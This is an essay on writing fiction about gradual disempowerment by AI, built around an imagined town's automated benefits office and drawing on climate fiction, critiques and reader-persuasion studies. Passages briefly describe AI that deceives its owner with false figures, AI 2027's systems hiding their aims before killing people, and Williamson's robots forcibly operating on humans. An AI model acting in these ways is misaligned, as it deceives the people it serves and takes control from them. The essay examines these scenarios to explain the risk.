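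Each repair can weaken the institution that carries it out. Once the state pays everyone's income, it no longer depends on taxing their wages, while they depend on it for food. Voters then have less leverage to hold a more powerful state to account. They also need good information to do so, but AI systems increasingly supply their news. The state could regulate those systems, but it would then have a say in what people may read about it, which could again weaken voters' control over it.

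Such a repair can work if it moves the burden to an institution strong enough to carry it, as when governments restrained businesses with laws against child labour. The repairs fail only if the other institutions are weakening at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues think they would be, because companies, states and individuals all have their own reasons to rely more on AI. That is a plausible prediction, but much depends on how quickly each institution changes.

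A novelist can turn the shell game into a plot by following one complaint. The council tells the claimant that the ombudsman handles cases like hers. The ombudsman's office has a backlog and uses the same supplier's software to decide which complaints deserve attention, so it sends her to her member of parliament. His assistant drafts a warm reply recommending the local newspaper. The newspaper's system calculates that readers rarely finish stories about housing allowances and refers her back to the council. Everyone who deals with her is kind and sincerely believes that the next office can help.

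The novel needs an earlier complaint that succeeded, to show that something has been lost. Without it, this may read as an ordinary comedy about bureaucracy, because offices were sending people from one counter to another long before computers. In year 2, a reporter prints a photograph of a family's eviction notice, the ombudsman telephones the council, and the family has its money by Friday.

### If the story has culprits

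Two critiques suggest that an account without villains may be wrong. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, points out that if AI does all the work and people own the AI, all the income goes to people, though perhaps to very few. In the hammer factory, the workers have lost their wages, but the owner still has the factory and the profits. The notes conclude that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue what people want, or end with a small group holding power.

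The owner's habit of approving prices without reading them does not refute this. She could hand every decision to an AI system and still be powerful, if it made money for her and stopped when she told it to. Rich people have long let others manage their fortunes. A writer can find out whether she still controls the hammer factory by having her try to sell it and give the money to her old workers. If the system carries out the sale, she has kept her influence, and the workers have lost theirs to her. If it delays the sale, or uses false figures to persuade her that a sale is impossible, the AI is misaligned.

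The notes make a similar point about governments. Their author finds it hard to see how a few dozen national leaders and heads of AI companies could all lose power if truthful AI advisers were warning them of the danger, since so few people ought to be able to reach an agreement. The author guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering everyone is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Nobody has data that could support or refute that number, but readers can fairly ask why leaders failed to prevent their own loss of power in any story where even the president is helpless.

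I find the notes less convincing on timing.

They suggest that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have stronger AI to help. But by the time the council in the benefits story tries to bring back hearings, it has nobody left who could hold them.

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out people who fight back. In his view, the scenarios include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but omit feedback that would slow it. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He thinks AI could divide societies into "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on it, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy to it.

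His examples support part of this, because they make it hard to believe that a town could go from forty caseworkers to two without a strike or even an angry meeting. They don't show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička says the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out, apparently from nowhere. The story of the benefits office can include both possibilities. A strike in year 3 stops the rent payments and wins the caseworkers a delay, but when the last two officers walk out in year 9, the claimants get their money as usual.

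Jedlička adds that whom the public blames for a layoff may matter more than what actually caused it. The town might well blame the remaining officer, because her signature is on every refusal, and somebody might scratch her car. A reader who has watched her sign will know that she has less power over the decisions than anyone else the claimants could name.

If the critics are right, the accurate story may have culprits, but they need not be conspirators. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds it much more convincing that an elite could let markets and competition disempower everyone else without setting out to seize power. In the benefits office story, the council leader could be this kind of culprit. In year 6, he reads in a memo that within four years nobody in the town will be able to decide a claim without the system. Keeping six trainees would prevent this and cost each household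 about two pounds a year. He understands the memo and is not cruel, but there is an election in the spring, so he writes "noted" in the margin and moves on to the next item.

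## Choosing the time span and the ending

The council leader who wrote "noted" on the memo in year 6 will probably still live in the town in year 10, when nobody can decide a benefit claim without the system. He may need to make a claim himself. Climate writers can rarely show someone living with the consequences of their own decision, because a person who approves a coal plant is usually dead before the worst of the damage arrives.

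### One lifetime

Climate projections commonly run to 2100, and the sea will keep rising for centuries after that because ice sheets and deep oceans respond slowly to heat. A child born this year will be in her seventies by 2100. A novelist who wants one character to see both the cause and the result has to choose a long life or a fast collapse. David Mitchell uses both in *The Bone Clocks* (2014), which follows a woman from her teens in 1984 to 2043, when gangs are robbing hungry survivors.

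Gradual disempowerment could fit into a much shorter story. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi's discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, reports several guesses about its speed. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, thought the process could take five to ten years. The researcher known as Davidad put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty years away. These guesses all come from people who were already worried about AI, and none is based on measurement. But the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would take decades to transform society, because organisations change much more slowly than software does.

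A novelist doesn't have to choose between these forecasts. In the story of the benefits office, the years run from the day the system arrives, so the story would be equally plausible whether that day fell in 2027 or 2050. The writer only has to decide how long the change takes in this town. Ten years is convenient because a caseworker who joins at twenty-five is thirty-five at the end, so the same people can appear in every chapter.

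A short time span makes it harder to explain why nobody objects. A town can forget its cold winters because the people who skated on the lake grow old and die. After only ten years, nearly every adult is old enough to remember when people argued with caseworkers, so the writer needs other reasons for the lack of objection. Some residents never claimed a benefit under the old system, and others have moved in from elsewhere. An eighteen-year-old who makes her first claim in year 10 was a small child when the system began sorting the post.

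How fast a change feels also depends on how much it disturbs people. In *Contemporary Fiction and Climate Uncertainty*, Caracciolo compares Covid-19 with the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attacks took place on a single day and television could show them, while the pandemic built up over months through counts of cases and deaths. He suggests that the pandemic felt even slower than it was because it disrupted people's routines and kept them at home. If he is right, ten comfortable years might feel very short. A claimant whose money always arrives has no reason to tell one year from another, so she may be surprised to learn how long ago the hearings stopped.

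### A machine that can answer

A writer about AI can also have the AI system talk to the people it ruins, which a climate writer can't do with a rising sea. Jack Williamson made good use of this in "With Folded Hands", a novelette in Astounding Science Fiction (1947). Underhill, who sells clumsy household robots in a small town, walks into a new shop and meets a sleek black machine called a humanoid. It offers him a free trial, then tells him in a sweet voice that it is time to discuss "the liquidation of your business".

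The voice can also be likeable. In Kritzer's *Better Living Through Algorithms* (2023), an office worker named Linnea installs a wellness app called Abelique because her boss insists. She fills in the questionnaire with the goals she thinks he would want. The app wipes her answers, tells her that her use of it is private, and offers her a report to forward to him that will make her look like "an obedient little worker bee". Linnea and most readers start to trust the app at about the same point.

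Readers may assume that a talking machine has a plan. If the benefits system makes excuses or changes the subject, they will start waiting for it to reveal its true purpose, and the story will become one about a deceitful machine. A writer can avoid this by making the system's answers true. Suppose the council leader asks in year 8 whether the town could still manage without the system. It says no and attaches a costed plan for training new officers. He thanks it and asks for a shorter version, but he is in another meeting when that arrives.

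### The missing last scene

The main difficulty is the ending. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence can keep shrinking without any event that could end the story. Absolute disempowerment does produce events, because people can no longer get food or shelter. But once characters are starving, readers respond to the starvation, as they would in a novel about a siege or a failed harvest, and may forget the earlier years when people had enough to eat but no say in what happened.

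Zvi separates the moment when people die from an earlier moment when they can no longer avoid it. He describes people in the meantime as "drawing dead", a poker term for a player who still has chips but will lose whatever card comes next. On Davidad's figures, the two moments would be at least five years apart, and perhaps nineteen. The earlier one matters more because it is the last at which anyone could have acted, but it could pass without anyone noticing. Zvi considers it possible that it already has.

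L Rudolf L, who has written one of the few stories on this theme, says that AI on this scale is hard to visualise and that concrete stories about it are lacking. He finds the lack odd because the online community he writes for loves fiction and many of its members expect a slow catastrophe. Their stories mostly involve a machine that seizes power quickly, which is more cinematic. He parodied the obvious plot for a slow story by pretending to fall asleep partway through a sentence about lots of people following their local incentives until they collectively lose control.

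Writers of stories about comfortable decline have usually added something to hold readers' interest. A writer can test such an addition by imagining the story without it and asking whether the characters have still lost anything.

### Adding a disaster

L Rudolf L's own solution, in "A Disneyland Without Children" (2023), was to start the story after everyone has died. Two astronauts, Alice and Charlie, reach a planet whose factories are still running. They watch an assembly line sew black bead eyes onto purple plush toys, load them into trucks and send them to nobody. The title comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels with no one left to benefit from them.

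In a cave, the astronauts find a skeleton and a set of disks containing a history of the planet, told mostly through about thirty headlines. In the early ones, AI takes over office work and then whole companies. Automated companies earn higher returns, growth reaches 21% a year in countries with advanced AI, and a prime minister reassures people that the statistics have never looked so good. Later headlines report starvation and trains that run over crowds blocking a railway without slowing down. The last inhabitant appears on video, rich on paper but unable to find food. The toys are still coming off the production line when Alice and Charlie conclude that the planet holds nothing useful to them and fly away.

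Even without the starvation, this would be a story about people who had lost their influence. According to one headline, people can hardly book a train ticket or move house despite record wealth, because companies prefer their more lucrative AI customers. That is close to relative disempowerment, and a novelist could write a book about a family trying to buy that ticket. It gets only one headline because the mystery of the empty planet depends on people having died. One reader complained that the story spends a long time on the astronauts' discovery and very little on how people came to be replaced. Another asked who was buying the products. L Rudolf L agreed that this exact future was unlikely but defended the general kind of failure as plausible.

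E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) gives more of its length to the living. People sit alone in underground rooms, where the Machine supplies them with food, light, music and conversation. Vashti, who gives lectures from her armchair, is content with this life, but her son Kuno has been to the surface and wants to go back. Then the Machine begins to fail. Beds no longer appear when people call for them, and later the lights dim and all communication stops. The silence alone kills thousands, because they have never heard it before. Vashti and Kuno find each other in a dark tunnel and die together as an air-ship crashes through the city.

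The breakdown makes Vashti notice what she lost years earlier. Forster marks the change with an event so mild that readers could miss it, the abolition of the respirators people need to visit the surface. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer study their subject, then find that they can compile good lectures about the sea from earlier ones. The Central Committee announces the decision, but Forster says the Committee is not its cause and is yielding to a pressure "which came no one knew whither". That phrase fairly describes what Kulveit and colleagues would later explain through competition and incentives.

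An even better scene for a modern writer begins when Vashti's music develops a gasping sound. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus and threatens to go over its head, but learns that any complaint about the Committee has to go through the Committee. When she asks whether other people have complained, it calls the question "unmechanical" and won't answer. The fault is never repaired, and after a while it stops irritating her and she hears the gasps as part of the melody. Nobody dies in this scene, but the reader sees that Vashti can't get the fault fixed and eventually stops wanting to.

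Forster's ending changes the risk, though. His Machine fails because people no longer understand it and it can't mend itself, so a reader could conclude that it needed better maintenance. Kulveit and colleagues instead fear institutions that run better and better without people. Forster also offers a consolation that their paper does not. Kuno tells his mother that people are living on the surface and that humanity "has learnt its lesson", so someone will be left to try again.

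Some recent scenarios add disasters too. *AI 2027* (2025), a chronicle of the near future by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In one, a booming economy supports the people who have lost their jobs, until AI systems that have been hiding their aims kill almost everyone with biological weapons. The prosperous years resemble relative disempowerment, but they lead up to the attack. A March 2026 *Book Box* column in the Hindustan Times describes *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a report by the research firm Citrini that tells its forecast as if it had already happened. Salaries disappear, so people stop buying things and consumer markets contract. Its publication reportedly rattled real stock markets. Investors will notice a crash, but a crash would also make everyone in the story look for a remedy.

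### Adding force

Williamson found a way to end a story without any shortage. His humanoids exist "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", and they take the last part so seriously that they forbid anything dangerous. They do all the work, watch everyone constantly, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Underhill and the humanoids' inventor, Sledge, try and fail to destroy the machines' headquarters on a distant planet. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up with no memory of what he made and says he is happy. In a passage that Galaxy Press quotes, the terrified Underhill assures a humanoid that he too is "perfectly happy", so that it won't operate on him. It takes him home, and he sits with folded hands because nothing is left for him to do.

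Stoddard points out in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* that Williamson was replying to Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots had to follow laws that protected people. Williamson kept the robots benevolent and asked what it would be like to live under their benevolence. He traced the story's emotional force to his early childhood on an isolated frontier, where adults were always protecting him from something.

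Readers recognise the loss in "With Folded Hands" because the humanoids use force. Without the surgery and constant supervision, Underhill would be a man with excellent servants and no job, and some readers would envy him. The force also makes the story quicker and simpler than gradual disempowerment, since the humanoids arrive as an organised power with a single rule and overrun the town in days. A writer who borrowed the surgery would be writing about captivity rather than gradual disempowerment.

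Early in Williamson's story, Underhill mends the screen on his kitchen door before the humanoids come to his house. He is good with his hands, once dreamed of building power plants, and whistles while he works. These few lines give the folded hands at the end most of their meaning. In the benefits story, a caseworker could take the same pleasure in resolving a difficult claim. The reader should see her enjoy this at least once before the system can do the work faster.

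The film *WALL-E* (2008) shows the loss through people's bodies. Humans have buried the Earth in rubbish and left on a luxury spaceship. After seven centuries of reclining in hovering chairs, they are so fat and weak that they can barely stand. They are cheerful and seem to have forgotten that life was ever different. When a robot brings back a living plant, proof that they could go home, the ship's autopilot tries to stop them because of a secret order from a human executive who died long ago. The captain struggles to his feet, switches the autopilot off and takes everyone back to Earth, where they start planting crops.

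Children can follow this, but viewers can see from the fat bodies and the ruined planet that something has gone wrong before they have to think about influence at all. If the passengers were slim and athletic and the ship orbited a healthy Earth, the captain's loss of influence would be harder to see and closer to the loss in the benefits office. He still has his uniform and title, but the ship flies itself. The ending also makes recovery depend only on courage and one switch. In year 10, the council can switch off the benefits system whenever it likes, but it would then need to find somebody who can work out the rent.

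### Adding a way out

Kritzer's "Better Living Through Algorithms" is the only one of these five stories in which the machine's help mostly does people good. An app called Abelique wakes Linnea early, tells her to leave work on time and gets her drawing dragons again, which she had given up at about ten. She and other users ring each other with reminders. The app pays the bills of people who lose their jobs for going home on time. Linnea's friend Margo, a journalist, eventually discovers that an AI runs the app, and that university researchers built the AI to make people happier and watched what it did.

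The story has no catastrophe. Once the secret is out, salespeople and spammers spoil the app, and Linnea drifts away from it to reality television. Then another artist she met through Abelique texts to suggest painting in the park. Linnea asks whether the app prompted the text. It didn't, and the artist just misses painting. Several people are already at work when they arrive, and Linnea gives a brush to an older woman who has brought only crayons.

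Readers disagree about what kind of story this is. Broken Engines' *A positive (maybe?) take on AI?* (2024) welcomes it as an original view of how AI could go right, on a fairly small scale. The Hindustan Times column describes it as closer to a "quiet dictatorship". The middle of the story partly supports the darker view, because the app chooses Linnea's meals, clothes and bedtime and knows her grocery budget without asking. The ending doesn't support that view, because the app asks less of her when she ignores her morning calls, and she leaves with a skill and new friends.

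The story won the Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes, so readers will clearly accept a pleasant machine and a peaceful ending. But the ending is satisfying because it gives the characters a way out, and that removes the disempowerment. A writer could restore it with a small change. If the other artist had answered that she wasn't sure whether the app had suggested the meeting, Linnea might still have gone to the park and had a lovely afternoon, but the reader would have to wonder whether either woman could have arranged it by herself.

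### Climate novels that stop before the end

Climate writers have been moving away from stories that end in catastrophe. Theodore McCombs, an environmental lawyer and novelist, argues in Reactor that an apocalypse relieves readers of responsibility, because nobody's choices matter much if the Earth is doomed. He describes climate change as a slow deterioration in which "Nothing is overthrown, but everything is worse." Sparks (2024), in *Ecocatastrophe Science Fiction Was Supposed to be a Warning, Not a Roadmap*, wants fewer stories about lone heroes battling to survive and more about collective response. She fears that end-of-days adventures teach people that they are too selfish and stupid to save themselves.

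McCombs reports an experience that counts against his own argument. The ruined world at the end of *The Bone Clocks* was the first thing that properly terrified him about the climate, and within a few years he had changed careers to work on environmental law. He also credits other influences, and this is only one person's experience, but a writer shouldn't assume that catastrophic endings only discourage people.

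The novels he admires avoid a final disaster in different ways. N. K. Jemisin's *Broken Earth* trilogy opens with its catastrophe and follows communities as they adapt to a worsening climate. Charlie Jane Anders's *The City in the Middle of the Night* is set on a planet with one permanently scorching side and one frozen side, where people have built complicated societies in the strip between them. Neither writer needs the world to end, because staying alive gives the characters plenty to do, whereas the claimants in the benefits office don't have to struggle to survive.

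Jenny Offill's *Weather* (2020) is a closer model, since its narrator is a librarian whose daily life goes on more or less as usual. She answers emails for a podcast about the climate, with questions ranging from how to save the bees to when humans will go extinct. Offill can leave the disaster out because her readers have seen the same news as the narrator and already dread it, even when they are reading about an ordinary school run. Readers of a story about a benefits office have no such dread, and many would like their own forms to be processed as quickly.

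Offill's form could still be useful without her readers' dread. The novel could print the benefits office's page of common questions twice. In year 1, people ask who will decide their claim, whether they can bring a friend to the hearing and what to do if the officer has made a mistake. In year 10, they ask when the money will arrive and how to change the colour of the screen. The page shows the questions people ask most, so the old ones disappeared when people stopped asking them, without the council deciding to remove them.

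McCombs adds that any future world will bear the scars of today's decisions. A town that lost its influence while life stayed comfortable might have none. If the story doesn't end in disaster, it needs another way to remind readers of an earlier decision at the end, such as having someone find the council's memo in a box.

### Three endings for the benefits office

In the first possible ending, the system breaks down in year 11, two days before the rent is due. The council calls former caseworkers, and a few come in from their gardens and new jobs, but the rules have changed since they left. Landlords send warnings. By the weekend, people are queuing outside a building most of them have never entered.

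An outage gives the writer a crowd, a deadline and a town that finally sees how dependent it is. It also teaches the wrong lesson, because readers will blame the fault. The story would seem to be about the need for a spare system, and would imply that all was well while the first one worked. A writer can use this weakness by adding one more chapter. On Monday the system comes back, and people cheer. The council holds an inquiry, which recommends buying a second system from another supplier, and everyone thinks this sensible. The former caseworkers get a thank-you card and go home. The outage is then the town's last good reason to train people again, and the story ends when the town spends the money on something else.

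The second ending is lasting comfort, in which nothing collapses and the final chapter resembles the first. In year 1, a mother complained at the counter about a wrong decision until the caseworker changed it. In year 20, her daughter gets a letter with the same mistake. She is briefly annoyed, assumes they know what they are doing, and goes to collect her son from football.

This comes closest to relative disempowerment, and it relies on readers to remember the mother when the daughter does not. Some will miss the connection and see only a happy ending that includes a dull letter. Writers who fear this often give the happy town a dreadful secret. *Eutopia is Scary*, an essay on imagining very good futures, describes an attempt to write such a story without a "seamy underside", which it treats as the obvious trick to avoid. A dreadful secret would be a mistake here too, because if the council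 turns out to be poisoning elderly residents, readers will take that for the real problem and be relieved to have found it.

Ending the story in year 20 with the fridge still full also implies that the comfort will last. Kulveit and colleagues would dispute this, because they doubt that institutions will go on looking after people they don't need. The writer can leave the question open by having the daughter also mention in her letter that her allowance will fall by three pounds a week from April. She can afford the cut and doesn't ask the reason for it, but the reader may notice that the next one could be thirty pounds.

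In the third ending, the town tries to take its decisions back and fails. The council hires the pleasant, intelligent applicants whom nobody could train properly, and gives them a tenth of the claims. They work late and care a great deal, but an answer takes three weeks instead of an hour, and they make more mistakes than the system. One of the residents who campaigned hardest for human officers loses her flat because a human officer misread a rule. After five months the council votes to hand the claims back to the system, and she speaks in favour.

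This is the best of the three endings for most writers. Characters want something, act on it and meet resistance, so the story has a plot without needing a fault or a famine. It also shows whether the town's loss is permanent, which the other endings can only hint at, because a reader can hardly judge that until somebody has tried to reverse it.

If the new officers are merely incompetent, readers will decide that the system should do the job, so the officers need some successes. For example, a frightened woman might tell one of them something she would never have typed into a form. Sparks's worry about defeatism applies here too, since a failed rescue may persuade readers that no rescue could have succeeded. Real towns have sometimes stopped short of full automation, as Kungsbacka did at least until early 2020.

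The invented town also had a chance to keep some trainees. During the debate on handing the claims back, a new councillor asks what that would have cost, and a clerk finds the memo from year 6. It would have cost each household about two pounds a year. The former council leader, sitting in the public gallery, recognises his own handwriting in the margin.

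## Testing a draft on readers

The way to find out what a story conveys is to give the draft to strangers and ask them. The writer of the benefits office story knows why the former council leader is dismayed to recognise his own handwriting, but a reader who skimmed the memo forty pages earlier may see only an embarrassed old man. The writer can't read the draft without that knowledge, and friends who have heard about the book for a year aren't much better placed.

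### What a reader has to see

A reader may notice that the office in the story has changed and not mind. She may mind for a reason the writer didn't intend, or understand everything and forget it within weeks. Each of these failures calls for a different revision, so it's worth asking readers about them separately.

| Outcome | Question | An answer that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| She notices a change | What is different in the town by the end? | "You can't get a person to look at your claim again." |
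| She counts it as a loss | Is the town better or worse off, and why? | "Worse, even though the money comes faster." |
| She names the right kind of loss | What has the town lost, if anything? | "Nobody there could decide a claim now if they had to." |
| She still thinks so a month later | The same questions again | Much the same answers, without rereading |

Readers should answer in their own words before they see any scales or boxes to tick. From a question such as "Did the town lose influence over its own decisions?" they can infer what they were supposed to find, and many will say they found it to be polite.

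Ten readers are enough to begin with. If three in ten people would misread a scene the same way, the chance that ten randomly chosen readers include none of them is 0.7 to the power of ten, or about 3%. Ten readers will therefore probably reveal the misreading, but they are too few to show how common it is.

### When readers see something else

Some readers will envy the characters, say the town sounds lovely, and ask when their own council is getting the system. They may have missed the loss, or they may have seen it and still think the bargain is a good one, as the more contented of the two claimants does. The writer can find out which by asking them what a resident could do about a wrong decision. A reader who answers "talk to someone at the office" has missed the point of the story. If she answers "nothing, but it's hardly ever wrong", she has understood it and disagrees, and the writer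 shouldn't revise the draft just to change her mind.

Other readers will blame a malicious machine, saying that it wanted control or was hiding something. The writer may have caused this by carelessly writing that the system "refused" a claim or "insisted" on a form. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a briefing about its risks. The briefing described AI in human terms for some participants but not for others. The researchers also looked at whether people who had read the human terms began to use them. A writer can check for the same effect by asking readers to retell the plot and underlining every verb that gives the system a motive.

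Readers may also think the story is only about unemployment, since thirty-eight people leave the office and redundancies are familiar. To check, the writer can ask readers whether the town would be fine if all thirty-eight had found better jobs. Readers who say yes have missed what the writer meant.

Readers of climate fiction also draw lessons that the writer didn't plan. *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, by the literary scholar Schneider-Mayerson, describes a survey of people who had read Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Water Knife*, a thriller about drought and refugees in the American Southwest. A cashier from Pennsylvania, who called himself very liberal, came away valuing his tap water, but also afraid of people without water and what they might do to him to get it. In Literary Hub's *On the False Promise of Climate Fiction*, the novelist Karen Russell describes a reader of her story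 "The Ghost Birds", in which all birds are extinct. The story made him want to save money so that his children could buy water and air. Both men at least saw the harm, which a reader of the benefits office story might miss entirely.

### How much a climate story changed its readers

The best guide to what a short story can do is an experiment by Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*. The subjects were 1,671 Americans, according to *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* (2024). All were "concerned" or "cautious" about climate change, two of the six groups into which Yale researchers divide the public. Some read Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", set in a future drought, and others read Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", in which a businessman and a former climate scientist talk on a plane. A control group read a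 David Foster Wallace story unrelated to climate.

The dystopia and the conversation had similar effects. Compared with the control group, readers of either story became more worried that climate change would harm them and future generations, and expected more droughts, poverty and refugees. Schneider-Mayerson calls the effects small to medium. Schneider-Mayerson, Weik von Mossner and colleagues (2023) call them small in their introduction to *Empirical Ecocriticism*, which reprints the experiment. A month after the experiment, the researchers questioned the same people again and no longer found a statistically significant effect.

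Some effect may have remained that was too small for the experiment to detect. Schneider-Mayerson told Grist that nobody should expect one twenty-page story to change a life forever. He reasonably expects novels and repeated exposure to do more, though his experiment didn't test novels.

Other researchers have found effects that lasted longer. In *Climate Fiction, Real Impact*, a randomised trial with 1,014 people, one climate-themed episode of the television series *Madam Secretary* shifted beliefs and attitudes. The changes tended to shrink but often lasted seven to ten days. *Preaching to the Choir and Beyond* (2022) compared a memoir by an undocumented immigrant with a factual account of such immigrants, and in some cases the memoir still had an advantage after a month.

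*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared a single story with a non-narrative message such as a brochure. The stories changed attitudes and intentions more, both immediately and later, but the two kinds of message did not differ in their effect on beliefs. If this carries over to the benefits office, a story might do more than an essay to make readers care about the loss, but not to convince them that it happened. The comparison can't show how long a story's effect lasts, because a story can remain more persuasive than a brochure while the effects of both fade.

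### Experiments on stories about AI

No published experiment appears to have tested a story about gradual disempowerment. Researchers have tested other texts about AI, mostly to answer different questions.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of an AI apocalypse make people care less about present problems. They ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich. Concern about present problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings. A novelist therefore has some reason to think a story about the distant future won't make readers indifferent to a biased algorithm today. The result doesn't show whether readers would recognise a slow and comfortable loss of power.

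*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) set out to compare how AI experts reacted to different arguments for AI safety. Each expert received one of four passages at random. The passages included a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk.

Two studies used AI to write the stories. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system to write about their own lives under different policies on science funding (1,007 people) or satellite cybersecurity (894 people). Writing these stories made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's vignette did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively. Policy attitudes moved by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for cybersecurity, so the same method can change attitudes much more on one subject than on another. Powdthavee,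 Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from the future, in some cases supposedly from their own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations.

The experiment closest to the benefits office used short descriptions of government work instead of a story. For *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) recruited 1,201 people in Britain, who each read three descriptions, covering taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some versions, officials did the work. In others, AI did it with clear advantages, and some of these included a paragraph about a risk, such as decisions that people could not fully contest.

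People who read only about the benefits of AI trusted the government more than those who read about human officials, but they also felt less in control. On a scale from 1 to 7, the feeling of losing control averaged 4.14 for human officials and about 4.5 for beneficial AI. Adding a paragraph on contesting decisions raised the AI average to 5.36, an increase of almost 0.9 points, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations.

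This should encourage a writer, because it suggests that many people count the end of appeals as a loss even when they know the service is good. But Wuttke and colleagues stated the risk outright and asked people whether they agreed with sentences such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government", whereas a novelist wants readers to reach that thought from a locked room and a pile of boxes. The researchers also asked their questions straight after each description, so the study doesn't show what people thought a month later.

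### An experiment on the last appeal

A writer could test the benefits office story with two versions. In both, a claimant arrives in year 8 and finds the hearing room full of boxes. Only one version includes a scene from year 7, in which an officer hears the last appeal ever heard by a person, reads a doctor's letter and changes the decision. The other version has no replacement scene, because readers would react to that too. The extra pages might make readers care more simply by giving them more time with the characters, so the experiment can show whether the scene works but not exactly why.

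A computer should assign the versions at random. If the writer gave one to her book club and the other to her brother's colleagues, any difference in their responses might come from the readers rather than the versions. The invitation should promise a short story about a town and not mention AI risk, because that would attract people who already worry about it. Schneider-Mayerson similarly found in an earlier survey that readers of climate fiction were younger, more liberal and more concerned about the climate than non-readers. Sympathetic readers can make a story look more effective than it is. *Empirical Ecocriticism* suggests, based on an experiment with Alice Walker's "Am I Blue?", a story that argues for animal rights, that radical texts may fail with readers who don't already share their view.

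The writer should decide on the questions and how to analyze the answers before anyone reads the draft. Readers answer the open questions first, then rate from 1 to 7 how much say the townspeople have over benefit decisions by the end of the story. Two people who don't know which version each reader had then sort the open answers into categories such as lost influence, lost jobs, a hostile machine and no loss.

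One measure has to be the main one, and here it is the rating. If the writer tested four outcomes separately at the usual 5% threshold and the scene affected none of them, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴), assuming the tests were independent.

The number of readers depends on the size of the effect, d, which is the difference between the two average ratings divided by their standard deviation. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, d = 0.40 means a difference of 0.6 points. For two groups of equal size, a good approximation is:

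readers per version ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% threshold. The 0.84 comes from the 80% power target, which means the experiment would detect a real effect of size d four times out of five. For d = 0.40, the formula gives 98 readers per version. For d = 0.20, it gives 392, because halving the effect quadruples the number of readers needed.

The frozen-lake graph had an effect of 0.40 relative to the temperature graph, but one scene will probably have a smaller effect. The climate experiment compared a climate story with an unrelated one, while here both groups read almost the same story, so the writer should plan for an effect of 0.20.

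She also has to allow for people who don't come back after a month. If a quarter drop out, she needs about 523 readers per version at the start, or 1,046 in total. Wuttke and colleagues paid 90 pence for a survey that typically took six and a half minutes. At that rate, twenty minutes of reading and answering would cost about £2.80 a person. The first round alone would cost around £2,900 before fees, which is more than most novelists will spend on one scene.

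The experiment would be much cheaper with 100 readers per version, but it would have only about a 29% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.20. A disappointing result would therefore be very weak evidence about the scene. The problem is worse at the follow-up, when an effect that began at 0.40 may have halved and some readers will have dropped out. A writer with a small budget will probably learn more from thirty careful conversations with readers.

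### Persuasive, accurate or good

The version of the benefits office story that scores highest with readers might be the worst one. If the system in it were murderous, nearly every reader would report a loss and many would remember it a month later, but it would no longer be a story about gradual disempowerment. Even a subtler draft could persuade readers by making the old office kinder than any real office and leaving out the six-week wait.

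Readers' ratings can't show whether the events are plausible, so the writer would do better to ask someone who has run a benefits office whether a town could lose the ability to decide claims in ten years. She can check whether the story is fair by asking readers for the best reason to keep the system. If they're convinced of the loss but can't think of a reason, the story is probably one-sided.

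People can also enjoy a story without being persuaded by it. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, British and Belgian participants watched an episode of *The X-Files* full of conspiracies. They enjoyed it, but it did not make them more likely to believe in such conspiracies. A writer who mainly wants to change policy may not need a story. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* reports a British trial with 1,085 adults. Those who read scientific information supported climate policies more than those who read a climate story, although an animated version of the story increased donations the most.

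Some novelists reject measuring fiction by its effects. Omar El Akkad, who wrote *American War*, told Literary Hub that it was nonsensical to look for the perfect climate novel that would change people's minds and fix the crisis. Russell worries that a story written as an argument can sound like a very bad opinion piece. Emma Pattee, the climate journalist who wrote the article, once picked up Jenny Offill's *Weather* in her kitchen. Two hours later she was still standing there in tears, and she then had a call with the man who does her taxes.
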